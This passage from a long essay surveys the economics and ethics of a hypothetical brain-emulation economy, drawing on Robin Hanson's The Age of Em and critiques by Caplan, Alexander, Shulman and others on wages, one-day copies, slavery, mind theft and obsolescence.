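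| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Uncertain | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Uncertain |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

Emulations belong in the right-hand column, or close to it, because they have human minds and skills. Returns to scale then matter most. Trammell considers constant returns a fair approximation near today's conditions, since owners of natural resources receive only a small share of output. But an economy that doubled monthly would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, and scarce land or minerals might matter much more by then.

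Trammell also suggests, against the common intuition, that employers might still hire people even if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that can do a person's work may become expensive. With constant returns to scale, adding robots is like adding people, so wages needn't change if the rest of the economy's equipment grows in proportion.

Wages still depend on the cost of making a robot. In one of Trammell's examples, the wage is proportional to c^α, where c is the capital needed to make one human-equivalent robot and α is the exponent on ordinary equipment. If α is 0.3, making robots 1,000 times cheaper cuts wages by about 87 per cent. For emulations, c depends on how much computing power a brain needs, and the Oxford workshop's favoured estimates of that span a factor of ten million. If hardware cost rises in proportion to computing power,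 wages at the top of that range are more than a hundred times those at the bottom, assuming anyone would build emulations at the expensive end.

Wages can also fall with constant returns if investors stop buying the equipment that people use. Trammell describes an economy with one sector run entirely by machines and another where people and machines work together. As the automated sector becomes more productive, capital moves into it, until only the most necessary tools for human workers are worth buying. Investors might then not replace offices and vehicles built for human bodies when they wear out.

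In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages might change on the way to full automation. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need to do each one. As computing improves, machines take over more tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Wages rise at first because the remaining human work is scarce and valuable. Once too few of these tasks remain, people compete with machines, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. In a simulation where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages collapse before the 20 years are up, and growth settles at 18 per cent a year, which doubles output about every four years.

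A scarce natural resource makes the outcome worse. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10 per cent share of output, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people. In a simulation without scarce minerals, where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. Trammell objects that the level at which wages settle after full automation is arbitrary. Korinek and Suh get that level by making machines perfect substitutes while holding one model parameter fixed, and fixing a different one could give almost any level. He says he has confirmed this with Korinek.

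Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the literature, conclude that full automation would greatly raise growth and cut the share of output paid to labour, while wages might rise or fall. Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic about automation in general. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, wages are highest at a labour share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. As automation reduces labour's share, wages rise until the share reaches that level and then fall. With emulations, the amount of capital per worker would be hard to predict, because every copy is another worker.

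Some jobs might stay human because customers prefer a person. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects the people who work best with smart machines to become extremely rich and to pay others well for personal service. In Hanson's model, if work that only biological humans can do keeps a 5 per cent share of output, compared with labour's 25 per cent before, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages grow with it. If the share dropped all at once, wages would fall to a fifth of their old level and take about five and a half years to recover. Emulations could make such jobs rarer than other AI would, since a client who wants a therapist with human feelings might accept an emulated one.

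### Living on capital

People who own assets could do very well even if wages fall to almost nothing. An investment of $100,000 that grows as fast as an economy doubling every month would be worth about $410 million after a year. Someone with no assets who loses their wage has nothing to invest and still has to buy food in the first month.

Keeping pace with the economy might be difficult. Savings that double every two months instead of every month reach only $6.4 million in a year, and their owner's share of the economy shrinks to 1/64 of what it was. A person whose wealth is a suburban house or shares in the wrong company might do much worse. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), Brian Albrecht writes that predictions about inequality after AI depend on many things, including differences in investment returns. Hanson writes in his growth paper that biological humans'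 incomes can rise rapidly if they own a fixed fraction of capital, but he doesn't show that they would keep that fraction.

On Econlib, Caplan summed up his agreement with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth. Commenters doubted that most people would prosper. One said that most people own little capital and might have no way to acquire it. Another expected enormous land rents, so that anyone without enough land would struggle to pay for space to live. Hanson predicts that emulations would crowd into a few dense cities, which might delay this because land elsewhere could stay cheap for a while.

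Bostrom describes a bleaker possibility in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in the reading group post *Superintelligence 18*. Most biological humans in this scenario are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". They live among superintelligent machines and anti-ageing medicine but may be unable to afford them. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, replies that this might happen but isn't especially likely. She thinks biological humans would do well if they had some investments, kept most of their property from being stolen or cleverly taken, and didn't multiply too much. The risk of failing at any of these doesn't seem very large to her.

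Grace's view of population growth is plausible while the economy is booming, because human families can't double every few months. It is less plausible over centuries, because if economic growth slowed and some families kept having many children, each heir's share could shrink to the level Bostrom describes. One commenter on Caplan's post thought artificial wombs could make this happen sooner.

Property might also be a weaker protection than Grace assumes. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares biological humans to the landed aristocrats who owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. It argues that biological humans could enter a competitive AI economy owning everything, with the rule of law intact, and still lose their position. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that existing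 powers will become more entrenched, because AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people.

The two essays disagree about whether today's owners would keep their advantage, but neither gives much reason to expect that people who own nothing would do well. In an emulation economy, biological humans would also depend on emulations to run the companies they owned and to enforce their property rights. They would probably be far richer than most of those emulations and greatly outnumbered by them.

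## The Age of Em: a society of poor workers and one-day copies

Hanson's growth model predicts wages and output but gives little idea of how an emulated worker would spend a day. *The Age of Em* (2016; longer edition 2018) tries to fill this gap. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard results from economics, physics and psychology to one area of life after another. He builds a single detailed scenario, with topics ranging from cooling pipes to love affairs.

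Hanson makes modest claims for the accuracy of The Age of Em. In a review of the book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall. Alexander still finds the amount of detail odd, and mentions two pages on how people in the far future might swear. Each added guess makes the whole picture less likely to be right. If ten independent guesses each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about one time in nine. Hanson's individual arguments therefore deserve more trust than the whole picture.

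### Cities, clans and speeds

In an interview with Paula Klein of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson put the typical speed of an emulation at 1,000 times that of a biological human. At that speed, delays caused by distance would seem 1,000 times longer, and an hour's flight would feel like six weeks. With signals travelling at the speed of light, a reply from 15 kilometres away would seem to take a tenth of a second, which is quick enough for a normal conversation, but one from 1,500 kilometres away would seem to take ten seconds.

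Hanson therefore expects most emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities, which would consist mainly of computer hardware and the pipes that cool it. The pipes might fill half a city's volume, bringing in icy slurry and carrying away near-boiling water. According to Reason, he thinks these cities would probably be near the poles and the sea, with the first perhaps in Norway. They would be too hot for biological humans. Most emulations would work in virtual offices, though Hanson guesses perhaps 20 per cent would do physical jobs.

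About 1,000 clans would earn most of the wages. Hanson imagines that everyone would know each clan by a single name, such as "John", and would have met many of its members. An employer interviewing a John would already know how Johns behave under pressure. Clans would also take legal responsibility for their members. Firms would copy whole teams that had worked well together, and team members would usually start at the same time and end or retire at the same time. The typical worker would have 50 or more years of experienced life and be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists.

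Individual wages would be fairly equal, but emulations would run at different speeds. Managers and programmers would run fast, since a fast manager can coordinate more people. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels roughly eight times apart, because emulations at different speeds can't easily socialise. A dinner that lasts an hour for one emulation would last eight hours for a friend at the next level up. Each level might have its own district, and the faster ones would have higher status.

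### Poverty in comfortable surroundings

Hanson suggests that these workers, on wages close to subsistence, might work 12 hours of each day they experience. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply to one of Bryan Caplan's reviews, he notes that between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, or roughly six 12-hour days.

A factory worker in 1830 might also have been cold, ill and badly fed, but Hanson expects emulations to have very beautiful surroundings and bodies that are never ill or dirty, because virtual comforts cost so little. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a participant objected that luxury could distract emulations from work, and that competition would eliminate any who cared about luxury. Hanson agreed that a workplace couldn't be too distracting but thought it could still be luxurious. The participant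 also suspected that such comforts would add little to happiness beyond a certain point.

In a virtual world, company costs much more than scenery. Hanson notes that filling such a world with intelligent characters would usually be too expensive, since each would need hardware comparable to an emulation's own. A worker on subsistence wages could live in a virtual palace but couldn't afford an intelligent butler. Leisure is also expensive, because an hour on a virtual beach costs as much to run as an hour at a desk and earns nothing.

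Poverty in this scenario means having little free time and nothing in reserve. Hanson argues that it would be less shameful than in rich countries today, because most emulations would be poor. That seems right when emulations compare themselves with colleagues, but faster emulations would have higher status, and biological humans might be extremely rich.

Low running costs make a comfortable life affordable but don't guarantee it. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't use hunger, pain or the threat of sudden death to make emulations work harder. Whoever controls the hardware could impose these as cheaply as simulated sunshine. Hanson's picture of comfortable poverty depends on emulations being free to leave bad employers, or on cruelty reducing profits.

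### Why most workers would last a day or less

Hanson's most unusual prediction is that short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the spur has finished its task and either ends or retires. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

Most of the saving comes from not paying for rest. A permanent worker needs hardware even while sleeping and relaxing, but a copy made from a rested emulation can start work immediately and stop before it needs to sleep. The hypothetical lawyer from the earlier sections costs $10,000 a year to run around the clock, or about $1.14 an hour. If she works 12-hour days, the hardware cost of each hour of legal work is as follows.

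| Who does the work | Hours run per week | Hours worked per week | Cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent worker, no days off | 168 | 84 | $2.28 |
| Permanent worker, two days off | 168 | 60 | $3.20 |
| A new copy each day | 84 | 84 | $1.14 |

Even shorter lives can save a little more. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson says mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, while rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. An hour of work therefore requires a six-minute break. A copy that ends after an hour never takes that break, so Hanson expects employers to divide many jobs into tasks of about that length.

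Alexander writes that if a surgeon's operations are unrelated to one another, an employer could save the surgeon's state after one night's sleep and start every copy from it. Each copy would operate until it was tired and then end, and another would take over, so none would need to sleep again. Alexander also describes an emulation that spends every day on holiday while a thousand new copies of it work each day. Every copy would remember a life of almost constant holidays, although 99.9 per cent of the emulations running at any moment would be at work.

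When a copy ends, everything it learned is lost except what it wrote down. This hardly matters for a routine contract, but a lawyer advising a company through a two-year merger needs to remember what the other side conceded in the first month. Hanson pointed out, in a comment on one of Caplan's Econlib posts, that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. In the table, a permanent lawyer with no days off costs twice as much per hour worked as a day copy, so she is worth employing only if her experience makes her at least twice as productive. Employers could also compromise by keeping one of a day's thousand copies and making the next day's workers from it. They would then lose only what the other 999 had learned separately.

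Hanson suggests using short-lived copies for jobs where forgetting is an advantage, such as counselling, auditing and police work. A police copy could search someone's private files, report only evidence of crimes and then end, erasing its memory of everything else it had seen. Two negotiators could each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy would show the other its secret evidence. The computer would output only a single yes or no, such as whether the second copy now agreed with the first, before both copies ended.

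### One copy's day

Suppose the lawyer's clan needs 50 leases drafted. The original sleeps, has breakfast with her husband and saves her state, and the clan starts 50 copies from the file. One of them is in a virtual office with a lease to write. She and the original shared one life until the file was saved, so she remembers the breakfast and agreeing an hour ago that there would be copies who wouldn't go home.

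She works for 12 hours with short breaks, which takes 43 seconds of real time because she runs at a thousand times human speed. At midday she asks another copy about a point of property law, and in the afternoon she learns that the client particularly dislikes arbitration clauses. She finishes the lease and writes a note about the client for whoever handles his next one. By then she is tired, and the office is about to close.

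The computer then stops running the copy and uses the memory for something else. The lease and the note survive. The original, who spent the day in meetings, reads the note the next morning but remembers nothing of the copy's afternoon. If the clan chose to retire the copy instead, it would run her at a much slower, cheaper speed.

### Whether the copy dies

Hanson expects emulations to think of a copy like this as "a part of them they choose not to remember" and not to regard its end as a death. He compares it to drinking too much at a party. The drinker may talk and laugh for hours and remember none of it the next day, but nobody thinks a person has died. On this view, the copy's end is also a loss of memory.

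The philosopher Derek Parfit gives this view its strongest support. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a machine that scans him and builds a replica on Mars while leaving him alive on Earth. The scan damages his heart, and he has only a few days to live. Parfit argues that he shouldn't find this much worse than ordinary survival, because the replica has his memories, character and plans. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity (an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits), not whether the later person is strictly the same individual. According to the summary in Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes, *Never forget where you came from*, Parfit has just as much reason for special concern about such a copy as about his own future self.

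Parfit also discusses a case very close to Hanson's party. Some sleeping pills leave a person awake for a while but erase the memory of that time. Someone still awake after taking one is in much the same position as the lawyer's copy in the evening, because the person who wakes up the next day will remember everything up to the pill and nothing after it. People take such pills without thinking that they are about to die.

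Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives as a copy. The PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, includes a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere from new matter. In 2009, 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. In 2020, the figures were about 35 per cent for survival and 40 per cent for death.

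Those who think the traveller survives can still disagree with Hanson about the lawyer's copy, because the traveller arrives with every memory intact, while the copy's last day is lost. Those who think the traveller dies would probably regard the copy as a new person from the start. *The Slow Death of the Self*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, takes this position, arguing that a copy is "its own separate individual" because a person is a pattern bound to particular matter. On that view, the lawyer's survival does no more for her copy than an identical twin's survival would.

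Another objection holds even if Parfit is right about what matters in survival. By evening the copy has a future of her own to lose. She has thoughts and perhaps friendships that the original doesn't share, and she could continue them tomorrow if somebody paid $27 for another day. Reason objects that every copy would be fully aware, with an identity of its own, and expects that ending them would cause conflict. The forgotten party is different because the partygoer goes on living, and there was never a second person who could have remembered the evening.

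Hanson doesn't answer this objection when he writes that deleting every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but deleting one made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. This is true for an employer, who can easily make another. But the copy loses the future she would have had, and the existence of others like her doesn't make that loss smaller.

A defender might reply that the copy wouldn't have existed without the arrangement, and that a good day is better than nothing. This is a reason to think creating her was good for her, but a weaker reason for ending her, since most people would reject the same argument from parents who had a child on condition that its life would be short. Her consent is also complicated, because the lawyer agreed at breakfast, when she could expect to be either the original or a copy, and by evening the copy knows which she is.

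How long the copy has lived probably matters too. Losing an hour of memory is close to what happens with the sleeping pill. After a year, the copy might have a different job, friends and opinions, and it would be hard to describe ending her as forgetting. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge. If it fades gradually, there is no particular hour after which ending a copy counts as dying rather than forgetting, and any legal limit on a copy's age would be somewhat arbitrary.

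Alexander thinks that whether a copy's end is really death is almost irrelevant to predicting what emulations would do, because the people who don't regard it as death would be the ones who volunteered to be copied for short tasks. *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, a pair of sketches on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, tries to make that choice imaginable to people who think being a temporary copy sounds like a bad deal.

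Some copies would presumably change their minds in the evening. Reason notes that they would have little chance to rebel, because their makers would give them only enough energy and computing time for the task. Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so a copy who noticed an unlocked way out might assume that her clan was testing her loyalty. These safeguards would make it easier to end copies, willing or not, so a lack of revolts would be poor evidence that they accepted being ended.

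### Why owning workers might not pay

An emulation is a file, and whoever controls the file can decide whether it runs and what it experiences. Slavery would therefore be technically easy, but Hanson argues that it would bring little profit at subsistence wages. In the lawyer example, an owner who covers only the lawyer's running cost saves at most $2,000 a year, but must guard her and may get worse work. If lawyers earned $100,000, owning one would save $90,000 a year.

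This argument is weakest early on, while wages are still high, because owning an emulation would be very profitable and the laws that might protect it would be new or missing. Competition later makes each slave less valuable, but someone who owned many could still have a strong reason to oppose emancipation. Even at $2,000 a year each, the owner of all 69 million lawyers in the example would gain nearly $140 billion a year.

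In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson looks to history for evidence. He says that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, that foragers kept none, and that about 0.3 per cent of people are slaves today. He also concedes that slavery must sometimes have been locally efficient, despite the costs of supervision and poor motivation, since owners didn't always replace it with debt or ransom. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) replied that some of Hanson's historical claims are wrong and others are disputable. Hanson's figure of about 10 per cent for the American South is certainly too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among the slave states' 12 million or so inhabitants, roughly a third.

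According to Hanson's review, most modern slavery is debt bondage, in which people must work for a creditor until they have repaid a loan. This is awkward for his scenario, because many copies would begin life in debt for their hardware and under contracts that gave the clan a share of their wages. A copy who can repay in a few years and then change jobs is much freer than one whose creditor also controls the only computer she can run on. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson insists that earning a low wage isn't like being a slave and that most poor people in history weren't slaves, but emulations are comparable to those people only if they can take their files elsewhere.

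Caplan predicts that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He reasons that neither most people nor the law would regard emulations as human. Biological humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and they could choose slavery.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that the first scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. This is a good reason to think the first volunteers would ask for legal protection. It doesn't show that they would get it, since they could be wrong about how they would be treated, and an emulation can't go back to its old body. People who were already dead when they were scanned couldn't negotiate at all.

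### Theft

Stealing an emulation can be profitable even when owning one isn't, because a clan has to recover the cost of training its members and a thief doesn't. A stolen copy of a bank's chief engineer would also remember the passwords and the system's weak points. The thief could question it, then restart it from the same saved state and try another approach, and the copy would not remember the earlier attempts. Hanson lists torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments as reasons most emulations would fear what he calls mind theft.

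Frequent backups protect emulations from accidents but make this worse. An emulation that saves itself every five minutes produces 144 archive copies in a 12-hour day, and each one it keeps is another file to guard. If a mind is stolen, its owner can never be sure of having found every copy.

Hanson expects thefts to provoke great moral outrage, and thinks good engineering could prevent many of them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he points to operating systems whose core programs are mathematically proven secure, and to designs that give each part of a system only the powers it needs. Caplan disputes Hanson's claim that well-designed computers can be secure from theft. Even a perfect operating system wouldn't stop a trusted employee from selling a file.

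### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan's most far-reaching criticism concerns who would be copied. Hanson assumes that emulations would behave much as people do now, with friendships, office rivalries and religious beliefs, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny sample of humanity. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's predictions about social life would be wrong.

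Caplan (2016) bases this on profit, since an owner must spend resources on frightening a defiant slave but not a docile one. Slave owners in the past sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who specialised in crushing resistance. An owner of emulations could instead look for someone already docile and make a million copies.

In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but argues that they would still be similar enough to us for comparisons to be useful. He adds that modern employees already accept being ranked and given orders at work more openly than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated, and are still recognisably human.

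In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the best evidence about emulations comes from the most productive people alive, and that the ones he knows aren't remotely robot-like. He says he read dozens of studies of what makes workers productive, and none favoured robot-like workers or tortured slaves. He asked Caplan to name any worker or group that fitted this description.

The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this point. Caplan had said that at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong if employers copied docile people and enslaved them. At Hanson's request, he checked five random pages, picked out 23 quotations and lowered his figure to 80 per cent. Hanson set aside four of the quotations as misreadings or unsuitable for judging, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. He attributed half of the 12 to Caplan's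 view of emulations as robot-like, and without those the share would fall to about 31 per cent. Five pages are a small sample, and both judges had an interest in the result.

Caplan points out a weakness in Hanson's evidence about productive people when he discusses pain as a motivator. Research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. An employer has to tolerate a brilliant engineer's independent temperament to keep the engineer from leaving, but an owner doesn't. Today's most productive people may therefore show which personalities succeed in a free labour market but reveal little about which ones an owner would choose.

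Caplan's example of Stalin's nuclear scientists doesn't support his argument about docility either, because the Soviet state chose them for their ability. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design its hydrogen bomb, later became the country's most famous dissident. If ability and independence often go together, an owner who wanted docile ems would have to accept less able ones, and a competitor that hired free ems could get a better engineer for only slightly more than the owner spends on hardware.

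Employers might avoid that trade-off by altering the people they copied. Alexander suggests that they could give selected parts of an emulated brain the equivalent of a strong stimulant, without bodily side effects, and could control the parts that produce pleasure. He considers an emulation whose boss controls its reward centre to be worse off than a slave. Such a worker could be brilliant and obedient, and might never want to think about anything but the task. Hanson finds such extremes of submission and overwork implausible, and his scenario allows only small changes to emulated minds. Stimulants might count as a small change, since people already take them at work.

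## How emulations could die from poverty or go out of date

Unlike Hanson's short-lived copies, which end on schedule, a permanent worker expects to carry on, but she can do so only while somebody pays for her hardware. In *Down and Out in Nanoland*, a message to an internet discussion group about nanotechnology, Hanson (1990) argued that most people in an age of emulations might live near the edge of poverty. He called the claim outrageous and asked readers where it went wrong. By "poor" he meant that people would have most of their capital in their own bodies, would spend most of their time managing it for fear of bankruptcy, and would accept harsh and alien working conditions to survive. Many would die anyway, because their minds would be erased if they went bankrupt.

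A biological human who goes bankrupt may lose a house or a business but keeps their brain. Most emulations would rent the hardware that serves as their brain, so they could lose it if they went bankrupt. A bad loan could ruin one copy while the rest of her clan prospered, and a change in technology could make millions of copies useless in the same week.

### Debts and failed ventures

In his 1994 essay, Hanson considers ventures that will probably fail but pay very well if they succeed. A clan makes a copy to try one. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and loses her hardware.

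Suppose that starting a copy and running her for a year costs $10,000, and that she has a 1 in 20 chance of earning $400,000. A clan that makes one copy will probably lose its money. If it makes 100, it spends $1 million and can expect about five to succeed, earning $2 million in total. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the clan has only about a 12 per cent chance of making a loss. Even if the plan works, about 95 of the copies will face eviction.

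Hanson expects selection to favour emulations who accept these odds and regard a failed copy's end as a loss of memory. He doesn't expect it to favour recklessness by a whole clan. A clan that bet everything on a single 1 in 20 chance would usually disappear. In a footnote, he suggests that the winning attitude to each short period's return is roughly logarithmic, which means refusing any bet that could lose everything, whatever the odds.

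### When clients want less work

The lawyer in the running example earns $12,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run. Suppose clients start to want fewer contracts at any given price. If every lawyer stays in the trade, the wage falls until clients are willing to hire them all. When demand shrinks to a fraction k of its old level, and e is again the elasticity of demand, the new wage is

wage = $12,000 × k^(1/e)

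A lawyer with no debts can survive on $10,000. A copy who still owes $1,000 a year for her training needs $11,000.

| Elasticity of demand | Fall in demand that ruins the indebted copy | Fall in demand that ruins the debt-free copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |

Many industries today have bad years in which demand falls by 9 per cent, and most of their workers live through them. The emulated lawyer is worse off because she has so little to spare. Savings would keep her running for a while, and she could try to change trades, but the running costs alone for a year of full-time study would be $10,000, which is five years of her surplus.

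### Replacement by a better-trained copy

The cost of study matters even more when a trade is growing and its methods change. The researcher Carl Shulman describes the problem in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), part of an exchange with Hanson on Overcoming Bias. He imagines a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of one emulation, Alice, all programmers who specialize in the same language. A new language replaces theirs. Copies of another emulation, Bob, know the new language and do the same work more cheaply, so Google prepares to evict the Alices.

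Google could retrain the Alices, but this would be extremely wasteful. At the lawyer's running cost, a year's course would cost $10 billion for a million copies and only $10,000 for one. Shulman therefore expects investors to train one emulation and let her copies replace everyone who missed the course. If that emulation were an Alice, the clan would keep its place in the market, but the million untrained Alices would still lose theirs.

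In an invented example, the older lawyer earns $12,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run. A rival lineage produces 25 per cent more work on the same hardware for the same pay. Clients can now buy the older lawyer's yearly output from the rival for $12,000 ÷ 1.25 = $9,600, so they won't pay her more than that, which is $400 less than she costs to run. Any productivity gain above 20 per cent would push her pay below her running cost, since $12,000 ÷ 1.2 = $10,000.

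The threshold depends on the gap between pay and running cost. If the newcomers would work for $10,500, a gain of just over 5 per cent would be enough. If wages were four times the running cost, the top of Hanson's predicted range, a rival would have to produce more than four times as much.

Talent alone would rarely produce a 20 per cent gain at the top of a profession. Hanson estimates that the best person in the world is about 3 per cent better than the runner-up, which implies that the runner-up's pay would fall from $12,000 to about $11,650. Shulman nevertheless argues that small differences in productivity lead to large differences in market share, because better workers can outbid the others for scarce hardware. He is probably right about new copies, since investors have no reason to fund a lawyer who is 3 per cent worse. Existing copies could survive longer by giving up part of their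 spare $2,000. A slightly inferior lineage might therefore shrink gradually as its leases ran out, while one whose training had become useless would disappear all at once.

Shulman expects repeated waves of replacement, so most emulations could reasonably expect their incomes to drop below subsistence soon. How soon depends partly on how fast they run. At 1,000 times human speed, a 30-year career takes 11 calendar days, and even in an economy that doubled every month, the job might not change much in that time. Hanson expects only slower emulations to see their jobs change before their careers end. But students could run fast too. At a million times human speed, they would finish a year's course in about half a minute, while other fast emulations would be inventing the new languages and tools. Nobody can say which effect would be larger.

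### Why a recession would differ from a famine

A recession might not kill large numbers of poor emulations the way a bad harvest killed poor farmers, because of what makes up an emulation's running costs. Hanson estimates that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. The argument that follows is an inference from that estimate and isn't Hanson's own.

The owner of an existing computer would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle. In the lawyer example the rent is $5,000 a year, and in a general slump it could fall almost to zero. The lawyer's pay could then drop by more than half, to a little over $5,000, before it made sense to switch off her computer. Energy would probably get cheaper too. The hardware would stay in use, so the number of running emulations might hardly change.

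Individual emulations could still die. Suppose the lawyer has a fixed lease at $5,000 and her pay falls to $9,000. She can't cover both the rent and the energy bill, so the owner evicts her and rents the machine for $3,500 to a new copy with no debts, possibly another copy of the same lawyer. A human landlord in a slump has a reason to be lenient because the building could stand empty for months, but an owner who can fill a vacancy in seconds has much less reason to renegotiate.

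A long recession would eventually reduce the number of emulations too, because nobody would build new hardware while rents were below the cost of building it. Hanson expects capital in this economy to be less durable than ours. If machines lasted two years and factories stopped making them, about half would be gone after a year.

Losing power stations or cooling plants would be more like a bad harvest, because there would be a physical shortage. If a third of the electricity disappeared, though, all emulations could run at roughly two-thirds speed, whereas a farmer already at subsistence can't live on two-thirds of the food. Rich emulations might instead outbid the rest to stay at full speed. The poor would then have to stop, though they could restart when power returned if someone had kept their files.

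Population figures would be a poor guide to how many emulations are evicted or replaced. If a city started the month with 100 million emulations, evicted 20 million and ended with 200 million, its census would show only growth, and if copies of Bob replaced copies of Alice one for one, it would show no change.

### Minds that grow inflexible and hardware that nobody supports

An emulation might go out of date even if its trade never changed. In 1994 Hanson suggested that minds might reach a limit of capacity after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years (years as the emulation experiences them). They might go mad in a way nobody has yet seen, or find it harder and harder to learn. In *The Age of Em* he narrows this to a few centuries, and in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he gives a useful career of perhaps one century, which would take about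 37 calendar days at 1,000 times human speed.

His reason is that complex systems that adapt to one environment become less able to adapt to another. This seems plausible, but there is little evidence to test it against. Nobody has lived for 200 years, and in old people today the effects of long experience are hard to separate from the effects of damaged blood vessels and dying cells, which an emulation need not have. Without that damage, minds might stay flexible for a thousand years or might still become rigid at 90.

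If Hanson is right, a clan would train only copies below some critical age and would keep archive copies of them. At 1,000 times human speed, a state saved 150 subjective years earlier would be only 55 calendar days old, so a worker restored from it would have relatively little news to catch up on. This solves the employer's problem, but the older worker still exists, with 150 years of memories that the restored version lacks, and must find some other way to pay for her hardware.

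Hardware could also go out of date. Hanson expects it to be specialised for running emulations, so a new design might not run old files without conversion. Suppose conversion takes $1 million of engineering for each clan. A clan with a million members would pay $1 each, but an emulation with no living copies would have to pay the full amount or stay on ageing machines until they could no longer be repaired. The danger is greatest for retired emulations from unpopular clans and for long-neglected archive copies.

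### Moving to slower hardware

In his 1990 message, Hanson wrote that an emulation in trouble could sell her better brain and move into a slower, cheaper one. He doubted that this would work for long, because a mind used to a certain speed, or to certain aids, might compete badly at a lower level and "fall steadily through the hardware levels". He wondered whether the fall would end in tape archives.

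The later assumption that cost is proportional to speed makes the difficulty worse. At human speed, the older lawyer earns $9,600 a year and costs $10,000. At half speed she does half the work, so she earns $4,800 and costs $5,000. She loses half as much money each year, but she also experiences half as much time. If she has $4,000 in savings, they last ten subjective years at either speed. Slowing down lets her raise cash by selling any hardware she owned and gives her more calendar time in which her prospects might improve, but her work still earns less than it costs to run her.

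Running more slowly may also make her obsolete earlier in her career. At a hundred times human speed instead of a thousand, her 30-year career would take nearly four months, and an economy that doubles monthly would grow about twelvefold before she finished. The steady fall Hanson describes could therefore happen even to someone who thinks well at the lower speed.

### Archiving and merging

Keeping an archive copy of an emulation is far cheaper than running one. If emulations can afford to save themselves every five minutes, saving the lawyer's state presumably costs no more than five minutes of her running time, about 10 cents, although storing it for decades would add to the cost. Poverty alone would then seldom be a good reason to delete someone completely, though fear of theft might be a better one.

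Being archived is no better for her than being deleted unless someone restarts her, and the harder problem is finding someone to pay for that. Employers would have no use for a lawyer who was evicted because her skills were worthless, and those skills would become more outdated while she was in storage. She could pay for it herself if she had left some money invested. If $100 grew with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth $12,800 after seven months, enough to run her for a year at human speed. But someone evicted for debt probably wouldn't have $100 to leave, and would depend on relatives, charity or curious historians.

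In 1990 Hanson suggested a kinder solution, in which an emulation about to go bankrupt could merge with another copy of herself. One set of hardware would then carry both sets of memories, and neither copy would experience dying. But he placed this in a later age, when people understand minds well enough to modify them substantially, and in his 2012 talk he still assumed that copies which have diverged can't recombine. In the main scenario, therefore, the poorest emulations couldn't avoid death by merging, and would have to hope that their money lasted until the era ended.

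### Slow retirement

Hanson's preferred option for a worker whom employers no longer want is to run her very slowly. In the 2012 talk, he suggests a thousandth of her former speed, which is so cheap that it might be easier than ending her and less distressing for everyone. The world would seem to her to speed up, and she would see what the future held. He thinks this might not be a bad retirement.

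If the lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run at human speed, she costs $50 a year at 1/200 of that speed. A subjective year still costs $10,000, because it takes 200 calendar years. Slow retirement is cheaper only because invested money grows in the meantime. At a return of 5 per cent, $1,000 provides $50 a year indefinitely, but it would run her at human speed for only 37 days. While the economy was doubling every month, investing about $6 would be enough to provide the $50 a year.

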